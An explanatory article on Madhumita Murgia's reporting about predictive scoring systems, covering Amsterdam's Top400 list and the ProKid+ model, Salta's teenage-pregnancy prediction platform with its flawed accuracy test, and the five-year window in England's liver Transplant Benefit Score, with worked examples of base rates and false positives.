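# Madhumita Murgia's reporting on predictive algorithms in welfare and policing

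## Murgia's reporting and how public bodies score people

Madhumita Murgia is an Indian-British journalist who covers artificial intelligence for the Financial Times. Her book *Code Dependent: Living in the Shadow of AI* (2024) is about people whose lives automated systems have changed. Some of her reporting covers predictions that public bodies make about individuals. Amsterdam drew up a list of young people it thought likely to turn to serious crime. Officials in Salta, in north-west Argentina, used a model to identify girls likely to become pregnant in their teens. In England, a computed score ranks patients waiting for a donated liver. All these systems use a person's records to estimate their future, and someone in authority then acts on the estimate.

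Murgia grew up in Mumbai. She earned degrees in biology and clinical immunology at Oxford and worked there on an HIV vaccine, according to SXSW London's biography, *Madhumita Murgia*. Her literary agency's profile, PEW Literary's *Madhumita Murgia*, adds a master's degree in science journalism at New York University and a first job at the technology magazine Wired. In 2014, as a young editor at Wired UK, she became curious about the profiles that advertisers compile from people's browsing. She told the trade magazine Publishers Weekly that she worked with a data company, Eyeota, to see her own profile. It was surprisingly accurate about her behaviour and personality as well as her shopping and travel, and she realised for the first time how close such data could come to predicting what a person will do.

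She then became technology editor of the Daily Telegraph. In about 2016 she joined the Financial Times, where she became European technology correspondent. The paper made her its first AI editor in early 2023, and Tobitt (2023) reported the appointment that February in *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech*. InPublishing's *Financial Times appoints Madhumita Murgia* described the job at the time as covering the business, policy and science of AI. She still held it on 1 June 2026, when SXSW London's *Building human-centred futures with AI* listed her as AI editor.

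In *Finding the Humanity in an Automated World* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview with Justin Hendrix for the website Tech Policy Press, Murgia said that her scientific training had inclined her to believe in new technology, and that Wired had an overly optimistic view of the world. By then, she called herself a realist about both the opportunities and the harms of technology.

### *Code Dependent* and its method

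The book came out in Britain in March 2024 and in the United States that June, and was shortlisted for the first Women's Prize for Non-Fiction. It has an epilogue and ten chapters, which the Brazilian edition, Murgia's *Refém do algoritmo* (2025), lists in this order (titles in English): "Your Livelihood", "Your Body", "Your Identity", "Your Health", "Your Freedom" (on Amsterdam), "Your Safety Net" (on Salta), "Your Boss", "Your Rights", "Your Future" and "Your Society". Murgia told Esquire in *How To Take Back Your Life From AI* (2024) that she built the book to start with the individual and end with wider society.

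Most chapters follow one or two people. The book opens in Nairobi with workers who label the images and text used to train AI systems. "Your Boss" follows Armin Samii, a computer scientist and food courier who wrote a program to check whether Uber Eats was undercounting the miles couriers travelled, according to Data & Society's *Living in the Shadow of AI and Data*. Murgia visited her subjects where they lived, and describes their streets and homes at length. In *Guilt by Algorithm*, his review for the Literary Review, Carl Miller found the book "as much a travelogue and a series of pen portraits as anything else". He quotes Murgia as wanting encounters that "clearly showed the consequences of our dependence on automated systems".

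That sentence describes a search for consequences, so the cases are not a random sample of how governments or companies use AI, and Murgia does not present them as one. She calls her dozen or so interviews with gig workers a drop in the ocean of the work on that subject, a remark that Open Magazine's *A Manifesto for AI Users* highlights. Oldfield (2024), a harsher reviewer, objected in *Book Review* that the book gives no clear methodology or justification for its choice of subjects.

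Murgia told Hendrix that her whole book fights against the "black and white perception" of AI as either good or bad. She said most of what she found was in between, either good intentions that go wrong or faulty software introduced into public services that were already failing. She writes largely favourably about Ashita Singh, a doctor in rural western India who uses an app as a second opinion when she checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis.

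The technology in the Amsterdam and Salta chapters is older and simpler than the chatbots that now dominate discussion of AI. Murgia submitted her manuscript two months after ChatGPT appeared, and did most of her reporting before its release. The Kirkus review of *Code Dependent* quotes her definition of AI as "complex statistical software" for finding patterns in large sets of real-world data. That definition describes the systems that score individuals almost literally.

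Reporting like Murgia's is good at showing what happens to a person after a prediction. A mother can describe the letter that arrived about her son and how the neighbours and the police behaved afterwards. Her account cannot establish how often the software picks out the wrong boy, because that depends on everyone on the list and everyone left off it. Working out how often this happens takes some arithmetic and some understanding of how officials arrive at a score.

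### How a risk score is made

A risk score is a number, computed from past records, that estimates how likely a person is to do or experience something. Murgia told Vieira, of the LSE Business Review, that police forces have used statistical predictions in two different ways. Some tools forecast where and when crimes will occur, so that commanders can send patrols there. Others score people. A court may consult a score when it decides on bail, and one British programme uses an algorithm to choose which arrested people will get social support instead of staying in jail. This section covers only the scoring of people.

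The predictions are based on records of past cases. To predict robbery by teenagers, an analyst might collect data on several thousand young people, such as their age, earlier contacts with the police, school absences and perhaps whether a brother has a conviction. The records have to go back far enough to show what each person did next, and they contain only what officials wrote down. Miller concludes from Murgia's cases that the state holds more data about poor people because they deal most with state services. A boy whose parents pay for a private therapist may have the same troubles as a boy with a social worker, but with much less about him in state records.

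The analyst must then decide what to predict. "Serious offending" is too vague to use as data, so the analyst needs an outcome that can be recorded as a one or a zero, such as an arrest for robbery within two years. A model trained on that outcome predicts arrests, which differ from robberies. Some robbers never get caught, some arrested teenagers did nothing, and police make more arrests for the same amount of crime where they patrol more heavily.

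Murgia described to Hendrix a medical study that shows how much this choice matters. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, studied knee pain. Black patients in the United States often report more pain than doctors can explain from their scans. A model trained to reproduce the doctors' readings would have reproduced this gap. Obermeyer instead used the patients' own reports of pain as the outcome, and his model predicted pain in Black patients much better than doctors did.

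With the records and the outcome in hand, the analyst fits a model. A common and fairly simple kind, logistic regression, gives every item in the file a weight, adds up the weighted items and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the facts in a person's file, such as the number of police contacts, and the b's are the weights. Fitting means searching for the weights that make the computed probabilities best match what the past teenagers went on to do. More elaborate methods replace the sum with something harder to read, but the principle is the same. Murgia describes it for machine learning in *How Vulnerable Low-Wage Workers Power AI Algorithms*, an extract from the book, where she writes that software learns to "spot statistical correlations in enormous pools of data". The analyst should then test the model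 on people whose records weren't used in the fitting, since a model can match its training data very well and still predict badly for other people.

Suppose the model gives a new teenager a score of 0.12. If it is well calibrated, about 12 in every 100 past teenagers with that score committed the offence. The score describes a group with similar records, and doesn't show why any of them offended or which ones did. For instance, a weight on a brother's conviction reflects only that such convictions and offending went together in the past data. The weight would be there whether the brother was a bad influence or both boys lived on a street with many patrols.

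Somebody must also set a threshold, the score above which the system flags a person for attention. Data alone can't determine the threshold, because it depends on how harmful each of the two possible mistakes is. If officials judge that missing a future robber does nine times as much harm as wrongly flagging a harmless teenager, they minimise the expected harm by flagging everyone whose probability exceeds 1 in 10. (The general rule is to flag a person when p is greater than F / (F + M), where F is the harm of a wrong flag and M the harm of a missed case.) Officials who think a wrong flag does serious harm will set a much higher threshold. In practice the threshold often depends on the budget, and a programme with room for 400 people takes those with the 400 highest scores. In a ranking such as the one for liver patients, the cutoff depends on the supply of organs.

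The flag affects no one until an official acts on it by offering a tutor, sending a social worker, or asking the police to watch the boy. The official may also look into the case and decide that the flag is a mistake. How often that happens depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output more than its accuracy warrants. Murgia names this bias as one reason such systems do harm. She told Hendrix that people expect the machine to produce the correct answer, when it is a "predictive statistical engine" and will never be perfect.

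### An invented example

In this invented example, a city has 10,000 teenagers, of whom 200 will commit a robbery in the next few years. A model flags 140 of those 200. It also flags 10% of the other 9,800, or 980 teenagers who would not have robbed anyone.

| | Will commit a robbery | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 980 | 1,120 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,820 | 8,880 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

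This model is decent by ordinary standards, since it finds 70% of the future robbers and leaves 90% of the others off its list. Yet only 140 of the 1,120 teenagers on the list, or 12.5%, are true cases. The other 980 are false positives, people a model flags for an event that would not have happened.

Most of the flagged teenagers are harmless because robbery is rare. There are 49 harmless teenagers for every future robber, so a small error rate among the harmless produces more names than a high success rate among the robbers. The model flags 70% of future robbers and 10% of the others, so a flag multiplies the odds of robbery by seven, from 1:49 to 1:7, which is one true case in eight. If robbery were ten times as common, the same model would flag 1,400 of 2,000 future robbers and 800 of the 8,000 others, and nearly 64% of the list would be true cases. Serious crime by teenagers is rare,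 so a list of future offenders tends to contain mostly false positives, as in the table.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show this. The model in the example classifies 8,960 of the 10,000 teenagers correctly, or 89.6%, but a city that flagged nobody would be right 98% of the time.

Raising the threshold makes a larger share of the names on the list correct, but the city misses more future robbers. If a stricter cut-off flags only 60 of the 200 future robbers and 1% of the others, the list shrinks to 158 names, of which 38% are true cases. Most people on it would still not commit a robbery, and the city now misses 140 future robbers instead of 60.

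The score can still be useful. A teenager on the original list is about six times as likely to commit a robbery as a teenager picked at random, so the list is a reasonable place to start if the city wants to offer free boxing lessons or help with homework. A false positive then costs the price of some lessons. If the city sends police to their homes instead, the same list puts 980 harmless young people under suspicion to reach 140. Whether a list is acceptable therefore depends on what officials do with it as well as on its error rate.

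Medical screening also flags people wrongly, but its errors are easier to measure and correct. Murgia told Vieira about Mia, a British tool that reads breast scans, and pointed out that anyone can look up its false positive and false negative rates because it has been through peer review. A woman whom it flags wrongly can have further tests, which will usually clear her. Officials have no equivalent test for whether a boy will commit a robbery. Once they have intervened, waiting to see what he does cannot settle the question either, because if he stays out of trouble, he may have been a false positive or the programme may have worked. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs a comparison group of similar young people whom nobody flagged or visited.

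Murgia's argument starts with the people in the box of 980. She argues that systems that predict human behaviour will always make mistakes, and that these fall mostly on people who are already poor or marginalised, with nobody in place to catch the errors. She concludes that anyone judged by such a system should have due process. They should be told of the decision and the reasons for it, and get a hearing before a human being who can change it.

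## Amsterdam's Top400 list, the ProKid+ model and the Sardjoe family

Murgia's chapter on Amsterdam follows Diana Sardjoe, whose two sons were on different city lists. The Top600 listed people the police already knew for serious offences, and the Top400 listed young people the city thought might go on to commit them.

### Why Amsterdam drew up the lists

Around 2010 Amsterdam had a run of violent robberies. Overall crime was falling, but the mayor, Eberhard van der Laan, saw the remaining offences becoming more violent, and politicians doubted that arrest and punishment had much effect on the small group behind many of them. The city launched the Top600 in 2011. This history comes from *Top400*, a November 2022 report by the researcher Fieke Jansen, who read more than 4,000 pages that the city and the police released after a freedom of information request. She wrote it for the Public Interest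 Litigation Project (PILP), a Dutch legal group that was considering a case against the city, so it is a critic's reading of official documents.

The Top600 combines quick punishment with help, and more than forty organisations take part. Each person on the list has a "director", an official who writes one plan for all the services involved and coordinates their work. Van Grinsven and Verwest (2017) quote a director who argues that separate interventions never produce a breakthrough in behaviour, and that coordination and timing are essential. The city also hoped to keep the younger brothers and sisters of people on the list out of crime.

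In 2014 the city declared the Top600 a success, and the new governing coalition wanted to enlarge it to a Top1000. The bodies running it replied that there weren't enough offenders to fill even the existing list. The city settled on a separate list for younger people with lighter records, whom its documents call "young high potentials". Sources disagree about when this list, the Top400, began. Jansen puts the expansion in 2016, and the monitoring figures she charts start that May. PILP's web page on the case, *Top 400*, gives 2015, and the city gives November 2015.

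Mayor Femke Halsema, Van der Laan's successor, made the case for the list in a letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Recente media-aandacht voor de Top400-aanpak* (2022). She wrote that these young people already deal with the police, school attendance officers and child protection, and that before the programme those agencies often didn't share what they knew. She cited research showing that people who first commit a robbery or burglary as minors are more likely to have long criminal careers. A 2014 study of people on the Top600 had also linked the number and seriousness of their early problems to their later crimes. If that is right, help that starts only when a boy qualifies for the Top600 will often come too late.

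### Whether the lists reduced crime

The city based its 2014 claim of success on falling reoffending, the number of people leaving the Top600, and residents' awareness of the programme and confidence in it. None of this shows that the list worked. PILP points out that serious crime was already falling in Amsterdam, the rest of the Netherlands and Europe before 2011. Offenders also tend to commit fewer crimes as they grow older. The city's selection method would have improved the figures too, because it listed people when their records were at their worst, and people chosen at such a point usually do better afterwards, with or without help.

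In 2023 the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, the WODC, compared people on the Top600 with similar offenders who weren't on it, partly at the initiative of the programme's own steering group, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie WODC onderzoek Top600* (2023). *The effectiveness of the Top600 programme* (Beijersbergen, Tollenaar and colleagues, 2023), which presented the results, found no sign that the programme reduced reoffending. People on the list reoffended slightly more than the comparison group, according to DutchNews' *Amsterdam Top 600 youth crime prevention project flops* (2023). The researchers suggested that the police may have watched people on the list more closely and so caught them more often. They also thought the goal might be too ambitious for people with so many problems. Halsema called the result disappointing but said it was too early to draw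 far-reaching conclusions about the method.

The study measured only reoffending and left out the programme's two other aims, improving the prospects of the people listed and keeping their siblings out of crime. It didn't cover the Top400, but the city had justified that list partly by citing the success of the Top600. The WODC advised against expanding the Top600 until someone could show that it worked.

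In February 2025 Halsema announced changes to the Top600, including a new name from 2026 and more frequent checks on whether a person still needs to be on the list. The city also dropped the aim of keeping siblings out of crime, because it had given the impression that relatives would automatically join the list, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam changes approach against Top 600 repeat offenders* (2025). Algorithm Register's *Person-centred approach*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, lists both the Top600 and the Top400, later renamed Safe Alternative, as in use. The city last changed the entry in September 2025.

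### Getting onto the Top400

People, rather than a model, chose most of the Top400's criteria. Officials asked each borough for its ten worst troublemakers, and analysts searched police and care records for what those young people had in common. They combined the results with criminological research and their experience of the Top600. PILP objects that this method builds the boroughs' idea of a nuisance into the criteria, and that the same behaviour might leave no record in a district with fewer patrols. The young people on the list came disproportionately from poorer neighbourhoods with many migrants, although ethnicity and nationality were not among the criteria.

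In 2021 the city's website gave two routes onto the list. The first required an arrest in the past five years for a "high impact crime", such as robbery, burglary or serious assault, and at least three points from seven "care" criteria:

- a youth probation measure (which counted double)
- a child-protection supervision order
- frequent absence from school, or leaving without finishing
- at least three changes of primary school
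- involvement in domestic violence as a suspect, witness or victim
- an arrest as a suspect between the ages of 12 and 14
- an arrest in the past two years for selling fake drugs

The criteria for the other route were much easier to meet. They required one arrest as a suspect in the past five years, for any offence, and other entries in police databases about the young person or people close to them.

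Halsema describes a stricter list. According to the Gemeente Amsterdam letter, the criteria had always required at least two arrests, one of them for a high impact crime, and three care signals. She added that 88% of those who joined in 2022 were already under some measure imposed by a court. This is good evidence that the list in 2022 did not consist of boys who had only caused a nuisance. But the figure doesn't cover earlier years, and the second route described on the website contradicts the claim that these criteria always applied.

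The list was never full, and in 2017 it held about 200 people. Councillors asked why, since there was money for 400. One of the emails Jansen found contains the question "Can criteria be stretched?" Officials later added criteria for members of youth gangs. Halsema denied that political pressure had loosened the rules, and argued that a city willing to relax them would have filled the list. That is a fair point against the charge that Amsterdam took anyone it could find, but the emails do show that politicians treated the empty places as a problem.

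### The ProKid+ model

A third route onto the list, the police model ProKid+, was used only once, in July 2016. ProKid+, which Murgia and her reviewers call ProKid, scored young people aged 12 to 18 who had any kind of contact with the police. According to PILP, it used three groups of data. The first covers the person, including the incidents in which they were a suspect and how often these occurred. The second covers incidents at the home address and the people involved in them. The third covers associates, meaning people who are suspects in the same incidents.

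*De predictieve validiteit van het vroegsignaleringsinstrument ProKid Plus* (Delsing and Scholte, 2016), a test of the model that the Dutch police commissioned, contains the complete list of inputs. There are more than 200 variables, and some have little to do with the young person's own conduct, such as a bicycle theft at the home address or a housemate's connection with a suicide attempt. Incidents in which the young person was a victim or witness also count, because research had found that such children are more likely to offend later. A child could therefore get a higher score partly because somebody had hurt them. The list gives no weights, so it doesn't show how much any single item mattered.

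The model was a logistic regression, the weighted sum described in the previous section. Wientjes, Delsing and colleagues (2017) say in *Identifying potential offenders on the basis of police records* that its developers fitted it to police data on 31,769 adolescents from the Amsterdam region and part of Gelderland. They first tested which records from 2002 to 2007 predicted who would become a suspect in the following four years. They then refitted the model month by month with the predictive variables. The final formula sorted people into six risk categories.

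In the validation work, one version of ProKid+ predicted whether the police would register someone as a suspect of a violent offence, and a second did the same for property offences. These targets were much broader than the one Jansen describes, which was whether a young person would commit at least one robbery. Violent offences included robbery and murder, but also threats, simple assault and fights that had no follow-up. Property offences included shoplifting, stealing a bicycle and giving a false name.

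To measure accuracy, Wientjes and colleagues applied the model to 39,977 young people who had been in contact with the Amsterdam police in 2011. They report an "area under the curve" of 0.83 to 0.84 for violence and 0.82 to 0.83 for property offences. This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen future suspect above a randomly chosen person who will not become one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The 2016 test followed almost the same group, 40,149 people, until February 2016. Its results for violence were as follows.

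| Risk category | Young people | Later suspected of violence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 30,398 | 990 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 2,953 | 385 | 13.0% |
| 3 | 4,149 | 1,199 | 28.9% |
| 4 | 1,934 | 1,127 | 58.3% |
| 5 | 643 | 557 | 86.6% |
| 6 (highest) | 72 | 64 | 88.9% |
| All | 40,149 | 4,322 | 10.8% |

These results are much better than those of the invented model in the previous section, whose list was mostly false positives. Of the 715 people in the top two categories, only 94, or 13%, were false positives, and all but two of those 94 became suspects of some other offence. The share of false positives was low mainly because the predicted event was common. Everyone in the test had already been in contact with the police, and the definition of violence was wide. But the top two categories contained only 14% of the young people who later became suspects of violence. If the police had also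 flagged category 4, they would have found 40% of these young people, but about a third of everyone flagged would have been false positives.

There are reasons to discount the accuracy figures when judging the Top400. The test group included victims and witnesses, and three quarters of it fell into the lowest category. It is fairly easy to tell a girl who once reported a theft from a boy with five arrests, and ranking such pairs correctly raises the area under the curve. The city had the harder task of choosing among young people who had all been arrested before. The model was also tested on whether it predicted police suspicion, and Delsing and Scholte themselves question how well police data reflect the offences people commit. Their employer, the research firm Praktikon, had helped the police develop the model, so the test was not fully independent.

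### The 2016 trial and what parents heard

On 1 July 2016 the city added 125 young people to the Top400 based on their ProKid+ scores. Each of them also had to have at least one arrest as a suspect, and staff checked every case by hand to see whether a place on the list was proportionate. Records of being a victim or witness could add to the score, but nobody was put on the list for those alone.

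The human check had let all 125 young people through, but by December the programme's managers had doubts. They told the mayor in a memo that the 125 had committed no "serious" offences, which made it difficult to explain to parents why their children were on the list. Another memo, in June 2017, described the young people's behaviour as worrying enough for the authorities to want to step in early, but not always bad enough to justify an intensive programme with police attention.

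The managers recommended temporarily halting the use of ProKid+, which protected other teenagers from being selected by the model, but they kept the 125 it had already selected on the list for the full two years. Everyone on the Top400 stayed on it for at least two years, and the city could add another year for anyone who had been a suspect at least twice in the previous twelve months. Closer policing could therefore keep someone on the list longer.

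An internal briefing that Jansen found in the documents also told staff who spoke to the parents of the 125 "DO NOT NAME" the ProKid system, the likelihood of the child committing an offence, or the model's predictive value. Staff could tell parents that their son was on a list, but not that a computed prediction had helped to put him there, so the parents couldn't ask which records the police had used or whether those records were right.

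Halsema gave a different account in the Gemeente Amsterdam letter. She wrote that the city had explained the reasons to parents and children at the time, in the letter announcing the listing and at meetings. She said the city gave up ProKid+ because families found its weighing of risk factors too technical to follow. It is hard to see how families could have reached that view if staff had followed the briefing. Some staff may have ignored it, or parents may have complained about explanations that left out the main point. Halsema conceded that young people and parents had missed being properly informed and involved, especially in the first years.

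The justice minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, told parliament in December 2022 that the police had used ProKid+ only for this one trial and had not developed it further. In the same written answers, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2022), she said the police had phased out ProKid 12-, an older tool for children under 12, in 2019. They had begun work on ProKid 23-, an alert system with a different algorithm for people up to the age of 23, but had not yet built it or decided whether to use it. Halsema told a council committee the same month that she had no plans to use ProKid+ or any other algorithm to select people for the Top400.

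### The Sardjoe family

According to the NZ Herald's review of Murgia's book, the story begins with a letter from the mayor's office to Diana Sardjoe in the summer of 2016. It said that one of her sons, who had often been in trouble with the police, was on a list of violent young criminals. Her other son was on a separate list of teenagers who might become criminals. Sardjoe calls it "a crazy system" and says of the 16-year-old, "It messed his life up."

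Her son Damien had given an account in October 2021, in an article in the Taipei Times. He was 14 when he went on the Top600, after arrests for two street robberies, one of them violent. From then on, he said, the police raided his home whenever there was a crime in the area and routinely stopped him in the street to ask for identification. His older brother went on the Top400 before committing any crime, and later became involved in stealing scooters. Damien called the label "almost like a self-fulfilling prophecy" and remembered thinking, "They already think I'm a criminal, so I might as well do criminal stuff". By 2021 he was 20, had been off the list for three years and was a youth worker.

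The two accounts are consistent. A man who was 20 in October 2021 was 14 or 15 in the summer of 2016, and both accounts place the son with the police record on the Top600 and his brother on the Top400. They differ mainly in emphasis. The mother talks about the harm to the boy whom the city listed for what he might do, while Damien says most about his own experience. He was listed for robberies that had already led to his arrest, so the police would have had reason to watch him even without a list, though hardly to search his home after every local crime.

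City documents support what he says about being stopped. In interviews for the programme, one worker said of a boy on the Top400: "The police constantly ask for his ID when he walks down the street." Another said that officers who stopped these young people for riding without a bicycle light still saw them as "the Top400". When members of parliament asked whether the young people picked out by ProKid+ were stopped more often, the minister answered "no". She said the police had not used the algorithm for anything else. Both accounts can be true, because an officer who knew a boy was on the list could treat him differently without a score.

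The evidence that the lists pushed young people into crime is weaker. The NZ Herald says that children "often" turned to crime because they felt that the authorities already saw them as criminals. Damien describes that feeling, and his brother's thefts came after the listing. But the city listed his brother because it expected him to offend, so he might have stolen even if he hadn't been listed. The Top600 study found slightly higher reoffending, but closer policing could also explain that.

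It is also uncertain whether the city used ProKid+ to select the brother. According to the review, the city compiled the second list "with the help of" the model, but that describes the list as a whole and doesn't establish how he was added. The date of the letter and the absence of any earlier crime fit the group of 125, although everyone in that group had at least one arrest. He could also have been added under the ordinary criteria, which the city was using to add new names at least twice a year.

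The review also confuses the list with the model when it names truancy among the facts about a young person that went into ProKid. School absence was one of the care criteria that people had written for the Top400. The model's variables include breaches of the school attendance law only from the records of co-suspects, so a boy's own truancy did not count towards his score.

ProKid+ doesn't fit well with Murgia's description of such systems, quoted in the review, as ones whose workings "weren't fully explainable even by their architects". It had a fixed formula that its developers could have written out, and the minister published the list of variables with her answers to parliament. Families knew so little about it mainly because officials did not tell them. It was also unclear who was responsible for the Top600 and Top400 lists. When Damien gave his account in 2021, the police referred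 questions about the lists to the city council, which replied that the police were responsible for them.

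## Predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta and ranking liver patients in England

The Dutch police could compare ProKid+ scores with what young people later did. The government of Salta said its model could identify girls who would become pregnant years later, but it published no such comparison. Murgia describes the model's consequences in her chapter "Your Safety Net".

### The Salta platform

Salta is a poor and largely rural province. In 2017 mothers under 19 had 4,914 babies there, more than 18% of the province's births, according to *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* (Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda, 2023). That year the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, announced an agreement with Microsoft's Argentine branch to apply AI to the province's most urgent problems. The province and the company presented the Technology Platform for Social Intervention in Buenos Aires on 20 March 2018. It was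 meant to predict which children would leave school early and which girls would become pregnant.

Urtubey said at the launch that the province already knew of almost 500 girls it had to go and find. On 11 April he told a television audience that technology could identify girls "86 per cent predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy, five or six years ahead and "with first name, last name and address". *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023), a study of the platform and its political background, quotes these remarks from the broadcast.

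The province had collected the data in 2016 and 2017 in low-income districts of the city of Salta. Fieldworkers known as "territorial agents" went from house to house, asked questions, took photographs and recorded GPS positions. They surveyed just under 300,000 people, including 12,692 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. For minors, they asked the head of the household for consent. Refusing can't have been easy, because families depended on the same ministry for vaccinations and free milk, as the director of an observatory on violence against women pointed out in Wired's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That ‘Predicted’ Teen Pregnancy* (2022).

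Hagerty and colleagues list what the data set held on each girl:

- her age, ethnicity, country of origin and any disability
- her neighbourhood and the number of people in the household
- whether the bathroom had hot water
- whether the head of the household had dropped out of school
- whether she was pregnant or had been before

The agents collected no equivalent information from boys or men, and the data did not cover contraception, sex education, abortion or sexual violence. The model could therefore link pregnancy to a cold bathroom but not to a lack of contraceptives or an abusive stepfather.

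The developers used a "boosted decision tree". A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether a girl is over 15 or lives in a certain district. Boosting adds many trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Together the trees produce a probability for each girl, so the ministry received a list of names with risk scores.

### What followed a flag

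The ministry never specified what it would do for the girls on the list. Pedace and colleagues quote an interview in which the official in charge of the project spoke of "family strengthening" and a "human approach". When the interviewer asked whether the programme included sex education and contraceptives, the official said only that his team passed the results to the relevant departments. Salta's schools did not provide comprehensive sex education until 2018, although a national law had required it since 2007.

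Murgia walked through the barrio of Norte Grande with Norma Gutiarraz, one of the people she follows in the chapter. Miller, citing the book, reports that the system flagged nearly three quarters of families in some areas. A list that long barely narrows the search, and officials could have learned most of what it showed from a visit, since the families plainly lacked sanitation, health care, jobs and schooling. Nobody had explained the scheme to the participants, and it closed as a result, when almost no women had yet seen a practical benefit.

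Other accounts are less definite about whether the programme ended. In 2022 Wired reported that it was still unclear whether the province had suspended it, and that no official data existed on its accuracy or results. None of these sources describes a girl who received useful help because the model had flagged her.

The platform gave officials a detailed view of people's private lives. Pablo Abeleira, the technology coordinator at the Ministry of Early Childhood, once demonstrated it to a journalist by opening a record at random. The record belonged to a pregnant 16-year-old and showed her medical treatments, her schooling, the water she drank and the risk levels of the people she lived with. Such access can invade a girl's privacy whether or not the prediction about her is correct.

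### Flaws in the accuracy test

Officials and developers gave several figures for the model's accuracy. Besides Urtubey's 86%, Abeleira said a pilot test in the city had a result "close to 90%", in the translation published by the Transnational Institute (2023), and the developers claimed 98.2% correct predictions. The Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires (LIAA) examined the method in *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019), which Hagerty and colleagues date to July 2018. The laboratory worked from a description that Microsoft employee Facundo Davancens had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Davancens thanked the ministry in the document, and journalists had linked the document to the governor's claims.

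Its first criticism concerns how Davancens tested the model. Only a small minority of the girls in the data had been pregnant, and a model trained on such data can do well by almost always predicting "no". He corrected the imbalance with SMOTE, a standard technique that creates artificial records by slightly altering real ones from the smaller group. He then split all the records at random into training and test sets, so many of the test records were near-copies of records the model had been trained on.

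Suppose, for example, that a survey covers 1,000 girls, of whom 100 have been pregnant. The analyst adds eight near-copies of each of those 100 records, which makes 900 records in each group, and then sets aside a random fifth of the total for testing. Each pregnancy record in the test set has eight near-copies, and the chance that all eight are also in the test set is about 0.2⁸, or less than three in a million. Almost every pregnancy record in the test set therefore has a near-copy in the training data, so the model can classify it correctly from memory.

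LIAA makes the same point with a model that uses only the girls' names. Names can't predict pregnancy, yet such a model would do very well in this test, because the copies would have the same names. The remedy is to split the data first and make copies only inside the training set. Because Davancens made the copies before splitting the data, the laboratory concluded that nobody could know the system's true accuracy.

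The copying also made pregnancy much more common in the test data than among real girls. As with the invented robbery model, when an event is rarer, a larger share of the flagged cases are false positives. If 100 girls in every 1,000 became pregnant, and the model were right about 86% of them and 86% of the other girls, about 41% of the girls it flagged would become pregnant.

More fundamentally, the survey could not support a forecast because it recorded a girl's circumstances and her pregnancies during the same visit. To predict a pregnancy five years ahead, the developers needed to know how girls had lived five years before they became pregnant. Household size, for instance, may have been a result of the pregnancy, since a new baby makes a household larger. The laboratory argued that the model could at best identify whether a girl was or had been pregnant, which the agents had already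 asked her.

The laboratory also doubted the pregnancy records. Many families hide a teenage pregnancy or end it in secret, and some groups may do so more than others. A model trained on reported pregnancies will give higher scores to girls from groups that conceal fewer pregnancies.

Neither Microsoft nor the ministry appears to have answered these criticisms in public. The pilot test that Abeleira cited does not resolve the timing problem, because by March 2018 nobody could have checked a five-year forecast made from data collected in 2016 and 2017. In September 2018 the World Wide Web Foundation urged the ministry to publish a technical report and document the platform's effects, but the ministry did neither. The ministry may have used a later version of the model than the one on GitHub, with a better test, but the timing problem would still affect any model trained on that survey alone.

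Critics also saw a political purpose. Urtubey opposed legal abortion and made his television claim in the week that Congress began hearings on it. One of the platform's partners was the Conin Foundation, a child-nutrition charity whose founder campaigned against abortion and contraception. Paz Peña and Joana Varon argued in an article for Global Voices that predicting teenage pregnancy gives opponents of abortion the "perfect excuse" to call abortion laws unnecessary. Hagerty and colleagues place the platform in the tradition of *puericultura*, an early twentieth-century eugenic theory of child-rearing under which the Argentine state closely watched poor mothers. The partners' views might explain why the data left out contraception, but they are weaker evidence of why the province wanted the model. The technical faults are equally serious whatever the motives were.

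### Sarah Meredith and the Transplant Benefit Score

Salta could have offered sex education to every girl in a district without predicting anything, but there are too few donor livers for every patient who needs one, so somebody has to decide who comes first. In a November 2023 article for the Financial Times, Murgia investigated how the health service makes this decision. The article centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis.

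Meredith found out by accident that a computed score would determine her place in the queue. Her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of how the score worked, and she learned that they could not override it and that she could not appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues give this summary of the article in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* They are critics of predictive decision-making in general but accept that a shortage of organs may justify it.

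Meredith eventually found a web app that a team led by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison had built to calculate the score. By entering a patient's details and changing the age, she could see how much the score favoured older patients without knowing the formula.

The Transplant Benefit Score came into use in 2018, when a national waiting list replaced regional ones. The older system ranked patients by the severity of their disease, which it estimated from a few blood tests. The new one uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Whenever a liver becomes available, a computer makes two predictions for each patient and subtracts one from the other:

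score = expected years alive with this liver − expected years alive without a transplant

Both predictions cover only the next five years because the designers had no follow-up data beyond that. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer of a liver, and if that patient declines, the offer goes to the patient with the next-highest score.

In the following invented example, the score puts a 65-year-old well ahead of a 30-year-old.

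| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive within the next five, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Years alive within the next five, without one | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Score | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Total remaining life with a transplant | 35 | 12 |
| Total remaining life without one | 6 | 2 |
| Years gained over a lifetime | 29 | 10 |

The younger patient stands to gain almost three times as many years, but nearly all of them fall outside the window. In 2015, three years before the score came into use, a patient group warned that a cap at five years "diminishes the benefits for younger patients".

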